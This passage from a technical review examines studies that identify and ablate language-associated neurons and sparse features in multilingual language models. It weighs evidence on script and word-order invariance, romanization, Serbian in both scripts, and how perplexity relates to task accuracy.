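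| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |

Compared with removing random neurons, removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points. In every model, this drop was larger than the one from removing the English neurons. A neuron that responds to digits or equations would also be labeled "code", because the other three kinds of text probably contain few digits or equations. With only 150 problems, differences of a few points could be noise, but in Llama the drop was also 13 points for the English neurons and 10 for the Chinese neurons.

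### Lesions in shared and language-specific weights

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, removed individual weights instead of neurons. They finetuned six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on novels in English, Chinese and French. For each weight $\theta$ and language $L$, they calculated the importance

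$$I_L(\theta)=|\theta|\sum_t\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L_L}{\partial\theta^{(t)}}\right|,$$

where $\mathcal L_L$ is the loss on that language and $t$ counts the training steps. They added the scores for the three languages and set the top 1% of weights in each part of the network to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

Like attribution patching, this score uses gradients to roughly estimate an ablation's effect. Cui and colleagues therefore selected the shared weights by their expected effect, so the damage from ablating them shows that the estimate works, not that weights or neurons that encode something common to all languages are important.

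They used a different rule to choose language-specific weights. They ranked all weights by importance in each language, then scored each weight by its percentile in the target language minus its higher percentile in the other two. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 20th for English and Chinese scores 0.40. A weight at the 99th percentile for French and the 90th for the other two scores only 0.09, though the model probably needs this second weight more for French. Removing the language-specific weights did much less damage to the model, but the rule makes that result more likely even if some weights that matter for only one language are essential.

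Cui and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with brains, so they used the models' activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the shared weights lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing one language's weights had a smaller effect, which was largest for native speakers of that language. This difference between speakers is evidence that the language-specific lesions did more than general damage. But a model's activations could become worse at predicting brain scans without the model losing its ability to write the language.

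### The number of neurons

LAPE and the method of Armstrong and colleagues both select neurons by their activity, so selecting by activity rather than relevance cannot explain why their results differ so much. The number of neurons removed probably explains more. Mistral 7B has 458,752 MLP neurons, the same number as Llama 3.1 8B. Armstrong and colleagues removed about 9,200 of them for each language. In Llama, LAPE selected 715 neurons for Chinese and 61 for English.

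Removing smaller sets can still do considerable damage. Removing 0.5% of Mistral's neurons, or 2,293, raised its loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. Removing 2% raised it by 8.58 nats, and the increase levelled off at about 9 nats by 5%. The same 0.5% cutoff raised Qwen's loss by only 0.57 nats, so removing the same proportion of neurons can have very different effects in different models.

LAPE's settings also affect how many neurons it selects. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. When Tang and colleagues increased the share of neurons they selected from 0 to 10%, zeroing the French neurons damaged French more and more, but it also damaged Spanish. Selecting more neurons therefore makes it easier to find that a language depends on them, but harder to show that other languages don't.

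### Perplexity and task accuracy

Studies can also disagree because they measure different kinds of damage. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that zeroing LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B clearly raised perplexity but hardly affected accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 74.4% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu. They conclude that the rise in perplexity does not lead to worse performance on tasks.

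Their results for XQuAD, a question-answering test, do not support this conclusion. After they zeroed the neurons for the language of the test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. They did not run a control with random neurons, so some of the drop could come from general damage, but the ablation clearly affected performance.

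Replacing the neurons' activations with their average on Chinese text lowered the share of exact answers in Chinese even further, to 10%. This keeps the signal that the text is Chinese and removes only the variation within Chinese, so at least some of these neurons must do more than identify the language. In Vietnamese and Hindi, the same replacement changed the score by only 1 or 2 points.

The distribution-based study reports perplexity and task accuracy for the same ablations, which makes the two measures easier to compare. The table shows some of its results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the rise in loss converted to a perplexity ratio. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test, and MGSM consists of maths problems in several languages. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

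| Neurons removed | Number | Perplexity ratio | Belebele | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | 61 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distribution-based, English | 188 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 715 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Distribution-based, Chinese | 27 | 1.01 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| LAPE, Japanese | 871 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| Distribution-based, Spanish | 616 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

By both perplexity and MGSM accuracy, the same sets of neurons have almost no effect when removed. For the other sets, perplexity is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model loses. Removing LAPE's Chinese neurons raised perplexity by only 40% but lowered MGSM accuracy by 8 points. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered accuracy by about the same amount but raised perplexity more than sixfold.

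One reason studies disagree is that a multiple-choice test depends only on which option gets the highest score. If an ablation makes every Chinese word half as likely, perplexity on Chinese text doubles. But if the answer options are equally long, their scores all fall by the same amount and the model gives the same answer. Neurons that mainly control which language the model writes in could therefore have a large effect on perplexity and a small effect on Belebele or XNLI. MGSM requires the model to write out a solution in the language of the question, so a single mistake can make the final answer wrong.

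Accuracy also stops falling near chance, while perplexity can keep rising. Llama 2 7B scored only 12 points above guessing on Vietnamese before Le and Li zeroed anything, so their test could not distinguish moderate from severe damage. The ratings of its written answers were also low to begin with, averaging 1.9 for Vietnamese and 2.4 for Chinese on a scale that starts at 1, and both rose slightly when Le and Li zeroed LAPE's neurons for that language. Tang and colleagues had found clear damage from zeroing LAPE neurons with a similar test, but their 70B model started at 3.7 and 4.3.

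## Which language units survive romanization and word shuffling

A neuron that fires mainly on Hindi might be responding to the Devanagari script, to common Hindi words or to Hindi grammar. LAPE cannot distinguish these, because ordinary Hindi text contains all three. At ACL in July 2026, Verma and colleagues presented a way to separate them. They rewrote the text in Latin letters, or shuffled its words, and checked whether the same units still counted as language-associated. This half of their study changes only the text, not the units.

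### Selecting units before and after a change

The study covers Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with the most detailed results for the 1B and 2B models. For the romanization tests, Verma and colleagues used the development set of FLORES+, which contains the same 997 sentences in many languages, so differences between languages don't come from differences in topic.

The ICU Transliterator, a rule-based program, romanized the sentences in two ways. One version kept diacritics and the other used only plain letters, so the Hindi word for fish would become "machalī" in the first and "machali" in the second. English text stayed the same in both versions, and Spanish lost only its accents in the plain one.

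Verma and colleagues then ran the selection separately on the native text and on each romanized version, using LAPE for neurons and its adapted form for sparse features. A unit is shared if both the native and the romanized run select it, and native-only or romanized-only if just one does.

The other test repeated the selection after shuffling the words within each sentence. It used FLORES+ and 1,000 examples per language from each of two other datasets. Shuffling preserves the words and letters but removes most of the syntax.

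To compare two lists of units, $A$ and $B$, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose LAPE selects 100 units for native Hindi and 100 for romanized Hindi. If 40 units are on both lists, the lists contain 160 different units and the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. A similarity of 0.25 thus means that 40% of each list survives romanization. If 75 units are on both, the similarity is 75/125, or 0.60.

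### Overlap after each change

The overlap between the units for native and romanized text was usually below 0.3, for both neurons and sparse features. It averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Romanized text shared almost no units with English. Even removing the diacritics changed most of the units, and the two romanized versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native text.

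Overlap was low in the first layers, which is unsurprising because different scripts produce different tokens, but it also stayed low in deeper layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around the ninth of 16 layers, and the overlap for sparse features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that models use separate units for different written forms of a language, which they call capacity fragmentation.

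Shuffling words changed the lists much less, with an overlap of about 0.60. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. The sparse features for several Latin-script languages were less stable. These languages share an alphabet and many word pieces, so telling them apart may depend more on how words combine.

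LAPE makes this result more likely because it counts only the share of tokens on which a unit is active. A unit that responds to certain letters or words wherever they occur has about the same share after shuffling. A unit that needs normal word order would become less active, so the high overlap is still evidence that most language-associated units do not depend on word order. The evidence is weaker for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are normally written without spaces between words. Verma and colleagues do not explain how they divided the text, and if they split it at spaces, shuffling would have left many sentences unchanged. This cannot account for the whole result, because Korean and Russian use spaces.

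The overlap after romanization is also hard to judge without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. Two random lists, each with 1% of a model's neurons, would have a similarity of about 0.005. LAPE first discards the less active neurons, and if only a tenth of all neurons remained, random lists of the same size drawn from them would have a similarity of about 0.05. The actual lists therefore overlap more than chance would predict, particularly in the 8B model.

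Running LAPE on two different samples of ordinary Hindi would also give an upper limit on the overlap to expect, by showing how much the list changes when the script stays the same. The samples here are far smaller than those Tang and colleagues used, so part of the change could be noise.

### English units that disappear

LAPE selects a group of English units only in the native run, even though the English text is identical in both runs. Verma and colleagues use this group in their later ablations.

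This can happen because a unit's LAPE score depends on its activity in all the languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in English and Spanish and on none in the other nine languages. Its score is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which is low. If the neuron responds to Latin letters, romanizing the other languages could make it active on 60% of tokens in all 11, which would raise its score to $\ln 11\approx2.40$. LAPE would no longer select it, even though its response to English is unchanged.

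In this case the conclusion about script is right, because the neuron was never specific to English. But a unit can also drop out because of how LAPE selects units. LAPE always selects the lowest 1%, so a unit with an unchanged score drops out if enough others now score lower. A small change in activity can also push a unit below the activity threshold. If the threshold were 50%, a neuron active on 52% of native Hindi tokens and 49% of romanized ones would be on only the native list. Low overlap therefore does not mean that the missing units stopped responding to the language. Comparing each unit's activity on native and romanized Hindi directly would show how many did.

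### Do the models understand romanized text?

A model that cannot read romanized Hindi might treat it as meaningless letters, in which case we would not expect the same units to respond to both scripts. To check whether the models could read romanized text, Verma and colleagues had them translate native and romanized sentences into English, with eight examples in the prompt. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another model's vectors to compare a translation with a reference. They probably used the rescaled version, in which unrelated sentences score around zero, because some scores were as low as 0.07.

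| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
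| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the larger models understand romanized text, so a lack of training on it cannot explain the low overlap. This is convincing for Russian and Bulgarian. But in both models, the other non-Latin languages except Hindi lose more than half of their score when romanized, and Llama 3 8B barely understands romanized Japanese and Korean. Spanish is a weak test because romanization hardly changes its text.

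The large drop for Hindi in Llama 3 8B probably reflects limited training on this kind of romanized Hindi, rather than a loss of information needed for translation. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds* (2026), models trained on romanized text from the start performed only 0.5% or 1.3% worse on average than models trained on native scripts, depending on the romanization tool. The two kinds of model performed about equally well in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese.

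Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the low overlap. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B, the score for romanized Hindi rose from 0.14 to 0.42, and the average overlap across languages more than doubled. A better test would compare each language's overlap with its translation score. If Russian had as little overlap as Japanese, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation.

### Typological alignment of the shared units

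Verma and colleagues next compared how well the units in each group predict the typological traits in lang2vec. In both small models, the units shared between native and romanized text had the highest average $R^2$ for language family, syntax and phonology. This held for both neurons and sparse features, though the gap was small for Gemma's neurons. Llama's sparse features scored much lower than its neurons, but the shared features still scored higher than the other sparse features.

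Word shuffling gave a different result. Neurons selected for both normal and shuffled text scored about the same on typological alignment as neurons selected for only one of them. Among sparse features, the shared group scored lower than the other two groups. Typological alignment is therefore associated with surviving a change of script, but not with surviving changes to the text in general.

Verma and colleagues also plot a baseline, but they define it in two ways. In the main text it is all units selected in either run, and in the appendix it is every neuron in the layer. The appendix's definition seems more likely, because the baseline is below all three groups in the shuffling test on Llama, and the average of a pooled set should lie between the averages of its parts. A baseline of every neuron shows that language-associated units follow typology better than ordinary neurons do, but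 it doesn't show whether surviving a change matters.

### Which languages make up the shared group?

English and Spanish units may be overrepresented in the shared group, because romanization barely affects those languages. Suppose every language has 100 units on each list. With an overlap of 0.11, each of the nine non-Latin languages contributes about 20 shared units, or 180 in total. If the overlap for English and Spanish is 0.8, they contribute about 89 each, or 178. English and Spanish, two of the 11 languages, would then provide about half of the shared group but only about 3% of the native-only group.

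Verma and colleagues do not break the groups down by language, so the actual proportions are unknown. English may contribute less than in this example, since Tang and colleagues found relatively few English neurons. But if the imbalance is large, the typology result partly compares units for two Western European languages with units for all the other languages. Those units could match more traits for reasons unrelated to script. Leaving out English and Spanish, or comparing the groups within each language, would settle this.

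The ridge penalty could favour the shared group as well, because it lowers the scores of units with small activations. Shared units have to pass the activity threshold in both runs, so they may be more active on average. However, the shared units in the shuffling test also passed the threshold twice and did not score higher.

The two typology comparisons also use different units. For romanization, Verma and colleagues average over units associated with a single language, but for shuffling they include units shared by up to three languages, or five for Gemma's sparse features. The contrast between script and word order might be weaker if both tests selected units by the same rule.

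Typological alignment changes with depth in ways that depend on the model and the kind of unit. In Llama's early layers, sparse features predict typological traits better than neurons do, but in later layers neurons predict them about as well. In Gemma, neurons predict family and syntax better at every depth, while sparse features predict phonology better. The two models' neurons differ most in the early layers, especially for phonology, and become more similar later.

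Some of the general rise with depth could come from the ridge penalty if activations are larger in later layers. But the penalty cannot explain why family becomes predictable earlier than phonology, because it shrinks a unit's slope by the same proportion for every trait.

### Serbian in two scripts

Hindi romanized by a rule-based program differs from what people type. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word for fish, which people type as "machli", without the extra "a" that letter-by-letter conversion inserts. The romanization test therefore changes the script and also introduces unfamiliar spellings, and either change could activate different units.

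Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed mapping converts one to the other without losing information. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse features that the same sentence activates in each script, using 30 sentences and five Gemma 3 models. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Rewording a sentence within one script changed its features slightly more than switching scripts did, with a similarity of 0.54.

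The effect grew with model size. In the 270-million-parameter model, the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.50 and unrelated sentences scored about 0.42. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.65 and 0.21.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne repeated the comparison with 300 FLORES+ sentences and every layer of Gemma 3 27B:

| What differs between the two texts | Average similarity |
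|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning (English and unrelated Russian) | 0.13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between scripts was 0.48, so the size of the effect depends on the model or its autoencoder. Still, changing the script affected the active features less than changing the language did. This seems to contradict the title of Verma and colleagues' paper, which states that models encode script over linguistic structure. Karne suggests their result may differ because models rarely see this kind of romanized text, so romanization changes how natural the text is as well as its script.

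Script still made a difference in Serbian. Karne selected features that respond to a sentence's content in both English and Russian, then counted how often they failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian. The failure rates for Cyrillic and Latin were almost equal in layer 16, at 21.3% and 20.8%, but were 34.6% and 25.6% in layer 53. The similarity between the scripts also fell sharply near the output, where the model has to produce the letters of one script.

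### Measuring all active features

The Serbian studies count every sparse feature that is active at the end of a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues count only the units that LAPE selects. This difference alone could produce opposite results in the same model. Suppose a sentence activates 22 features, about the average in one layer of Gemma 3 27B, and 20 of them respond to its content and grammar and two to its script. In the other script, the sentence activates the same 20 features and two different script features, so the similarity is 20/24, or 0.83.

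Suppose the 20 content and grammar features are also active in many other languages. LAPE excludes them because their entropy is high. Only the two script features remain on each list, so the similarity is 0. Both measurements are correct. The first shows how much of the model's activity changes with the script, and the second shows whether the units that distinguish languages do so by script.

One of the models that Verma and colleagues studied contains features that LAPE would exclude. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse features that represent grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, a model trained on 23 languages. For each property and language, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer and used gradients to find the 32 features that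 most influenced its predictions.

For some properties, these lists had a Jaccard similarity of up to 0.5 across languages, or about 21 of 32 features shared by a pair of languages. Random lists of 32 would almost never overlap, since the autoencoder has more than 22,000 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The lists for different properties overlapped by only 14% on average, so most of the shared features were not just active on everything.

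Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated the features that were on the lists of at least two languages, and the average accuracy of the probes for Llama fell to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features still lowered it to 64%. This shows that the probes rely on shared features, but not that the model does. In a separate test, however, they could change grammatical properties in the model's translations by setting such features to unusually high or low values.

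A feature that marks gender in 15 languages has high entropy, so it would not appear on Verma and colleagues' lists even if it survived romanization. The low overlap they found is therefore compatible with extensive sharing elsewhere in the model. It supports a claim about units that distinguish languages, which is narrower than their title's claim about how multilingual models encode language in general.

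Gurgurov and colleagues' results also fit the idea that language models represent content in a form shared across scripts, with a separate signal for the script. They used everyday romanized Hindi and Arabic, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. A probe could classify the script almost perfectly in the later layers. Adding a single direction at each layer could switch the output from one script to the other while largely preserving its meaning.

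They also found five attention heads that help control the choice of script. Replacing these heads' outputs on romanized Hindi prompts with their outputs on the Devanagari versions made the model write in Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Doing the same with five random heads never did. Verma and colleagues examined only MLP units, so they could not have found these heads.

A model can link the romanized and native-script forms of a word even if LAPE selects different units for each. Saji, Husain and colleagues, in *RomanLens*, found that intermediate layers often represent a word in romanized form before the model writes it in its native script. Gurgurov and colleagues saw the same when they asked models to convert words from one non-Latin script to another. When they decoded the intermediate layers as if each were the last, they found romanized pieces of the target word.

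Comparing the Serbian and romanization studies can't show how much the choice of units matters, because the studies also use different models, autoencoders and texts, and Karne examines only the last token of each sentence. Applying LAPE to Serbian in both scripts would show whether language-selective units also change between two familiar scripts. Counting all active features on native and romanized Hindi would show whether most of them stay active in an unfamiliar script.

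## Whether invariance predicts importance

Some language-associated units survive romanization or word shuffling, and others don't. Verma and colleagues ablated both kinds to find out which ones the models use. They conclude in their abstract that what a model writes depends most on the units that survive surface changes to the text, and less on those that stand out only for their typological alignment. Their results support this for word order, though not in every language. For script, the results from the two Llama models show the opposite.

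### The ablations and their results

Verma and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons, not sparse features. For each language they compared four groups:

- Order-invariant neurons, which LAPE selects for both normal and shuffled text.
- Order-sensitive neurons, which it selects only for normal text.
- Script-invariant neurons, which it selects for both native and romanized text.
- Script-bound neurons, which it selects only for native text.

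They set the neurons in the first two groups to zero, in all layers at once. In the last two groups, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average in another language, using English averages for Hindi text and Hindi averages for English text. They then measured perplexity on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons.

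The table gives the average perplexity ratio for each group, with the random control in brackets. The script test covered only Hindi and English. The controls marked ≈ are estimates based on the reported changes in perplexity.

| Model | Language | Order-invariant | Order-sensitive | Script-invariant | Script-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 1.08 (0.95) | 1.05 (0.98) | 0.31 (0.97) |
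| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.96 (1.04) | 0.95 (0.99) | 1.50 (0.96) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.94 (0.96) | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 0.94 (0.98) | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Hindi | 4.35 (1.02) | 0.86 (1.02) | 1.06 (0.99) | 7.74 (0.95) |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.83 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.82 (1.00) |
| Llama 3 8B | French | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.87 (1.02) | – | – |
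| Llama 3 8B | Chinese | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.98) | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hindi | 1.11 (0.95) | 0.40 (2.56) | 2.23 (1.04) | 0.68 (≈1.1) |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 3.05 (0.31) | 0.80 (0.31) | 0.90 (≈0.8) | 5.21 (≈1.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B | French | 1.55 (0.95) | 1.26 (1.40) | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chinese | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.08 (3.15) | – | – |

### Word order

In all 12 combinations of model and language, zeroing the order-invariant neurons left perplexity higher than zeroing the order-sensitive ones. The difference is clearest for Hindi in the Llama models, where zeroing the order-invariant neurons raised perplexity to 2.79 and 4.35 times its normal level. The difference is smaller for Chinese in both Llama models. These results are the best evidence for the claim in the abstract.

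However, a higher ratio does not always mean more damage. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing the order-invariant English neurons lowered perplexity by 7%, and zeroing the French ones had the same effect as zeroing random neurons. Zeroing the order-sensitive neurons changed perplexity more, lowering it by 17% in English and 13% in French. If any change in the output counts as use, this model uses its order-sensitive neurons more in both languages. Verma and colleagues describe the results as highly consistent across models, but English and French in Llama 3 8B don't fit the pattern.

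*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides a rough check on these figures. It zeroed all the neurons that LAPE had assigned to a language in Llama 3.1 8B, without dividing them by invariance. Perplexity rose by 0.4% for English, 13% for French and 32% for Chinese. The Chinese result agrees with the increase that Verma and colleagues found. The English and French results do not agree with theirs, because zeroing either group of neurons for those languages lowered perplexity in Llama 3 8B. The two studies used slightly different models, texts and sets of languages. Even so, it would be surprising if zeroing some of a model's English neurons lowered its English perplexity by 17% when zeroing all of them barely changed it.

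### Script

In the Llama models, replacing script-invariant neurons had little effect. The ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.06, the same range as the random controls for these models. Verma and colleagues report that the effects are statistically significant but small. Replacing script-bound neurons had much larger effects, with ratios from 0.31 to 7.74.

So in Llama, the neurons that do not remain stable under romanization matter more for generation. The paper's appendix acknowledges this in its summary of the ablations: "representations that are not tied to script, are not causally important in generation". The main text nevertheless concludes that neurons are necessary for generation if they remain stable under either kind of change.

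In English, Gemma follows the same pattern as Llama. Replacing its script-bound neurons raised perplexity fivefold, while replacing the script-invariant ones slightly lowered it. Hindi is the exception, because replacing Gemma's script-invariant Hindi neurons more than doubled perplexity and replacing the script-bound ones lowered it by about a third.

Romanization leaves English text unchanged, so the English results need a different interpretation from the Hindi ones. Many of the script-bound English neurons may simply respond to Latin letters, which no longer distinguish English once the other languages are romanized. A large effect from ablating these neurons shows that the model uses them on English text, but not that they are sensitive to changes in that text.

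### One neuron can be both invariant and sensitive

Judging from the overlap figures, many of the same neurons seem to be labelled invariant in one test and bound in the other. An overlap of 0.60 after shuffling means that about 75% of a language's neurons are order-invariant. For Llama 3.2 1B, an overlap of 0.11 after romanization means that only about 20% are script-invariant, so 80% are script-bound. If both tests start from the same list, at least 55% of the neurons on it must be both order-invariant and script-bound, because 75% and 80% together exceed 100% by 55 points. For Llama 3 8B, where the overlap after romanization was 0.25, the minimum is 35%.

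These are averages over languages, and the two tests used partly different texts and languages, so the true share for Hindi could be lower or higher. But a large shared group would explain why the tests seem to contradict each other. A neuron that responds to Devanagari letters, for example, would still respond after shuffling, which keeps the letters, but not after romanization, which replaces them. If the model needs this neuron to write Hindi, the neuron will count as evidence that invariant neurons matter in the shuffling test and that sensitive ones matter in the romanization test.

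On this explanation, a neuron matters because it is tied to the script, and whether it counts as invariant depends only on how the researchers change the text. The appendix comes close to this conclusion when it describes features tied to script as more important for generation. To test it, researchers could divide the neurons into four groups, according to whether they are invariant to shuffling and whether they are invariant to romanization, and ablate each group in the same way. If the tie to script determines importance, ablating the neurons invariant to shuffling but not romanization should do the most damage, and ablating those invariant to both should do little.

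### Mixed-script words

Verma and colleagues also examined what the models wrote after the ablations. Llama 3.2 1B mixed scripts within Hindi words when its order-invariant neurons were zeroed, writing the word for "tenants" as "किरायedarों". In another sentence, it wrote the first letter of "criminal" in Devanagari and the rest in Latin letters, then continued in English. Gemma inserted a Russian word and some Arabic letters into a Hindi sentence, and turned the Chinese name for Stanford into "斯坦ford".

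According to Verma and colleagues, no such mixed-script words appeared when they zeroed random or order-sensitive neurons. This is more specific evidence than the perplexity ratios, because general damage probably would not produce this error. But they don't report how often the error occurred, and their examples for Llama cover only nine of the 100 Hindi sentences. In one of the nine, even the undamaged model switched from Hindi to a string of English hashtags. Counting the mixed-script words with a simple program would show how much the ablation raised their rate.

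These errors are possible because models split Hindi words into several tokens. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reports 0.55 tokens per Devanagari character in Gemma 2 2B and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a ten-character word takes about six tokens, and the model could change script at any of them. If an ablation gave each token a 5% chance of being in the wrong script, about 26% of such words would contain an error. A common English word is often a single token, so the script can't change partway through it.

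### When perplexity falls

For Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the script-bound Hindi neurons with their English averages lowered perplexity to 0.31 times its normal level. Verma and colleagues found that the model often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which it predicts more easily, so the lower perplexity doesn't mean that its Hindi improved. Suppose the tokens of a Hindi continuation typically have a probability of 1/10 and those of an English one 1/3. Switching to English then lowers perplexity from 10 to 3, a ratio of 0.3, even though the model is writing in the wrong language.

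This explanation works only if the perplexity was measured on the model's own output. If it was measured on the original Hindi sentences, a model that leans towards English should assign them lower probability, and the ratio should rise above 1. Verma and colleagues do not make clear which text they scored.

In Llama 3 8B, the same replacement raised perplexity to 7.74 times normal. They attribute this to the model switching into other languages, such as Bengali. Language switching would then have to explain both a large fall and a large rise in perplexity, so we cannot tell from the ratio alone how badly an ablation damaged the model's Hindi. A better measure would be the share of outputs in the correct language, which Tang and colleagues had already used when they raised the activations of LAPE neurons.

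### How script neurons could affect perplexity

A model that writes Hindi has to choose both the right script and the right word. The probability it assigns to a token is the product of two factors:

$$p(\text{token})=p(\text{script})\times p(\text{token}\mid\text{script}).$$

An ablation could reduce the first factor and leave the second unchanged. Suppose a model normally gives almost all of its probability to Devanagari tokens when reading Hindi, and an ablation lowers their share to 36%. Every correct token becomes 2.8 times less likely, so the perplexity ratio is 2.8, about the same as for the order-invariant neurons in Llama 3.2 1B. But the model ranks the possible Hindi words in the same order as before. The large ratio is therefore not enough to show that these neurons support "core language modeling", as a heading in the paper says, because they might only keep the output in the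 right script.

Gurgurov and colleagues measure the first factor directly, by comparing the total probability of tokens that begin in the native script with that of tokens that begin in Latin letters:

$$m=\log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{nat}}}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{lat}}}e^{z_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, and $V_{\text{nat}}$ and $V_{\text{lat}}$ are the two sets of tokens. They used this margin to find attention heads that control the script. Applying it to the order-invariant neurons would show how much of the damage comes from losing control of the script.

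Their results also suggest why Hindi suffers more than English. When they zeroed the ten heads with the most influence on the script, Llama 3.1 8B answered 20% of native-script Hindi prompts in Latin letters. The same ablation never made it answer romanized prompts in Devanagari. Latin letters seem to be the model's default, so it needs a signal to write Devanagari but not English.

The model also seems to depend on this signal throughout the answer. When Gurgurov and colleagues patched their five script heads at every token, all answers to romanized prompts switched to Devanagari, but only 36% switched when they patched the heads at the first token alone. If the model selects the script again at each token, the script could change in the middle of a word.

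Saji and colleagues found that intermediate layers often represent a word in Latin letters before the model writes it in its native script, which may explain some of the mixed words. In the example for "tenants", the Latin letters "edar" are the next part of the same Hindi word in romanized form, rather than English. If the order-invariant neurons help to convert romanized forms into Devanagari, ablating them could leave parts of a word in Latin letters.

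A neuron with this job would only need to detect the script of the preceding text, which stays the same when the words are shuffled. This account fits Verma and colleagues' report that Gemma's text remained fluent after they zeroed its order-invariant neurons, although they did not measure fluency.

The link between the neurons and the attention heads is still a guess. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that MLP neurons might compute signals the heads use, but they did not ablate those neurons. Zeroing the ten heads left 80% of the Hindi answers in native script, so other components must be able to produce native script too. Zeroing order-invariant neurons while recording the heads' outputs would show whether the neurons affect the heads.

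### Typological alignment and use

In the script test on the Llama models, script-invariant neurons predicted typological traits best, but replacing their activations had the smallest effects. Order-invariant and order-sensitive neurons had similar typological scores but different ablation effects. In both cases, how well a neuron group encoded typological traits did not reliably indicate how much the model relied on it. Gemma's Hindi neurons are again an exception, since the script-invariant group had the larger effect there.

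For some typological traits, replacing a neuron's activations with its average from another language is a reasonable way to test whether the model uses the trait. Suppose a neuron is active in languages where the verb follows its object, such as Hindi. Setting it to its English average on Hindi text gives the rest of the model the wrong signal about word order. If the model relies on this neuron for word order, it should do worse on Hindi.

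The method cannot test traits that the two languages share, though. Hindi and English are both Indo-European, so a neuron that perfectly tracked membership in this family would have the same average in both. Replacing one average with the other would leave the signal intact, so the effect would be small even if the model depended on it. Using Hindi and Japanese instead would test this trait while largely preserving the signal for verb-object order, which Hindi and Japanese share.

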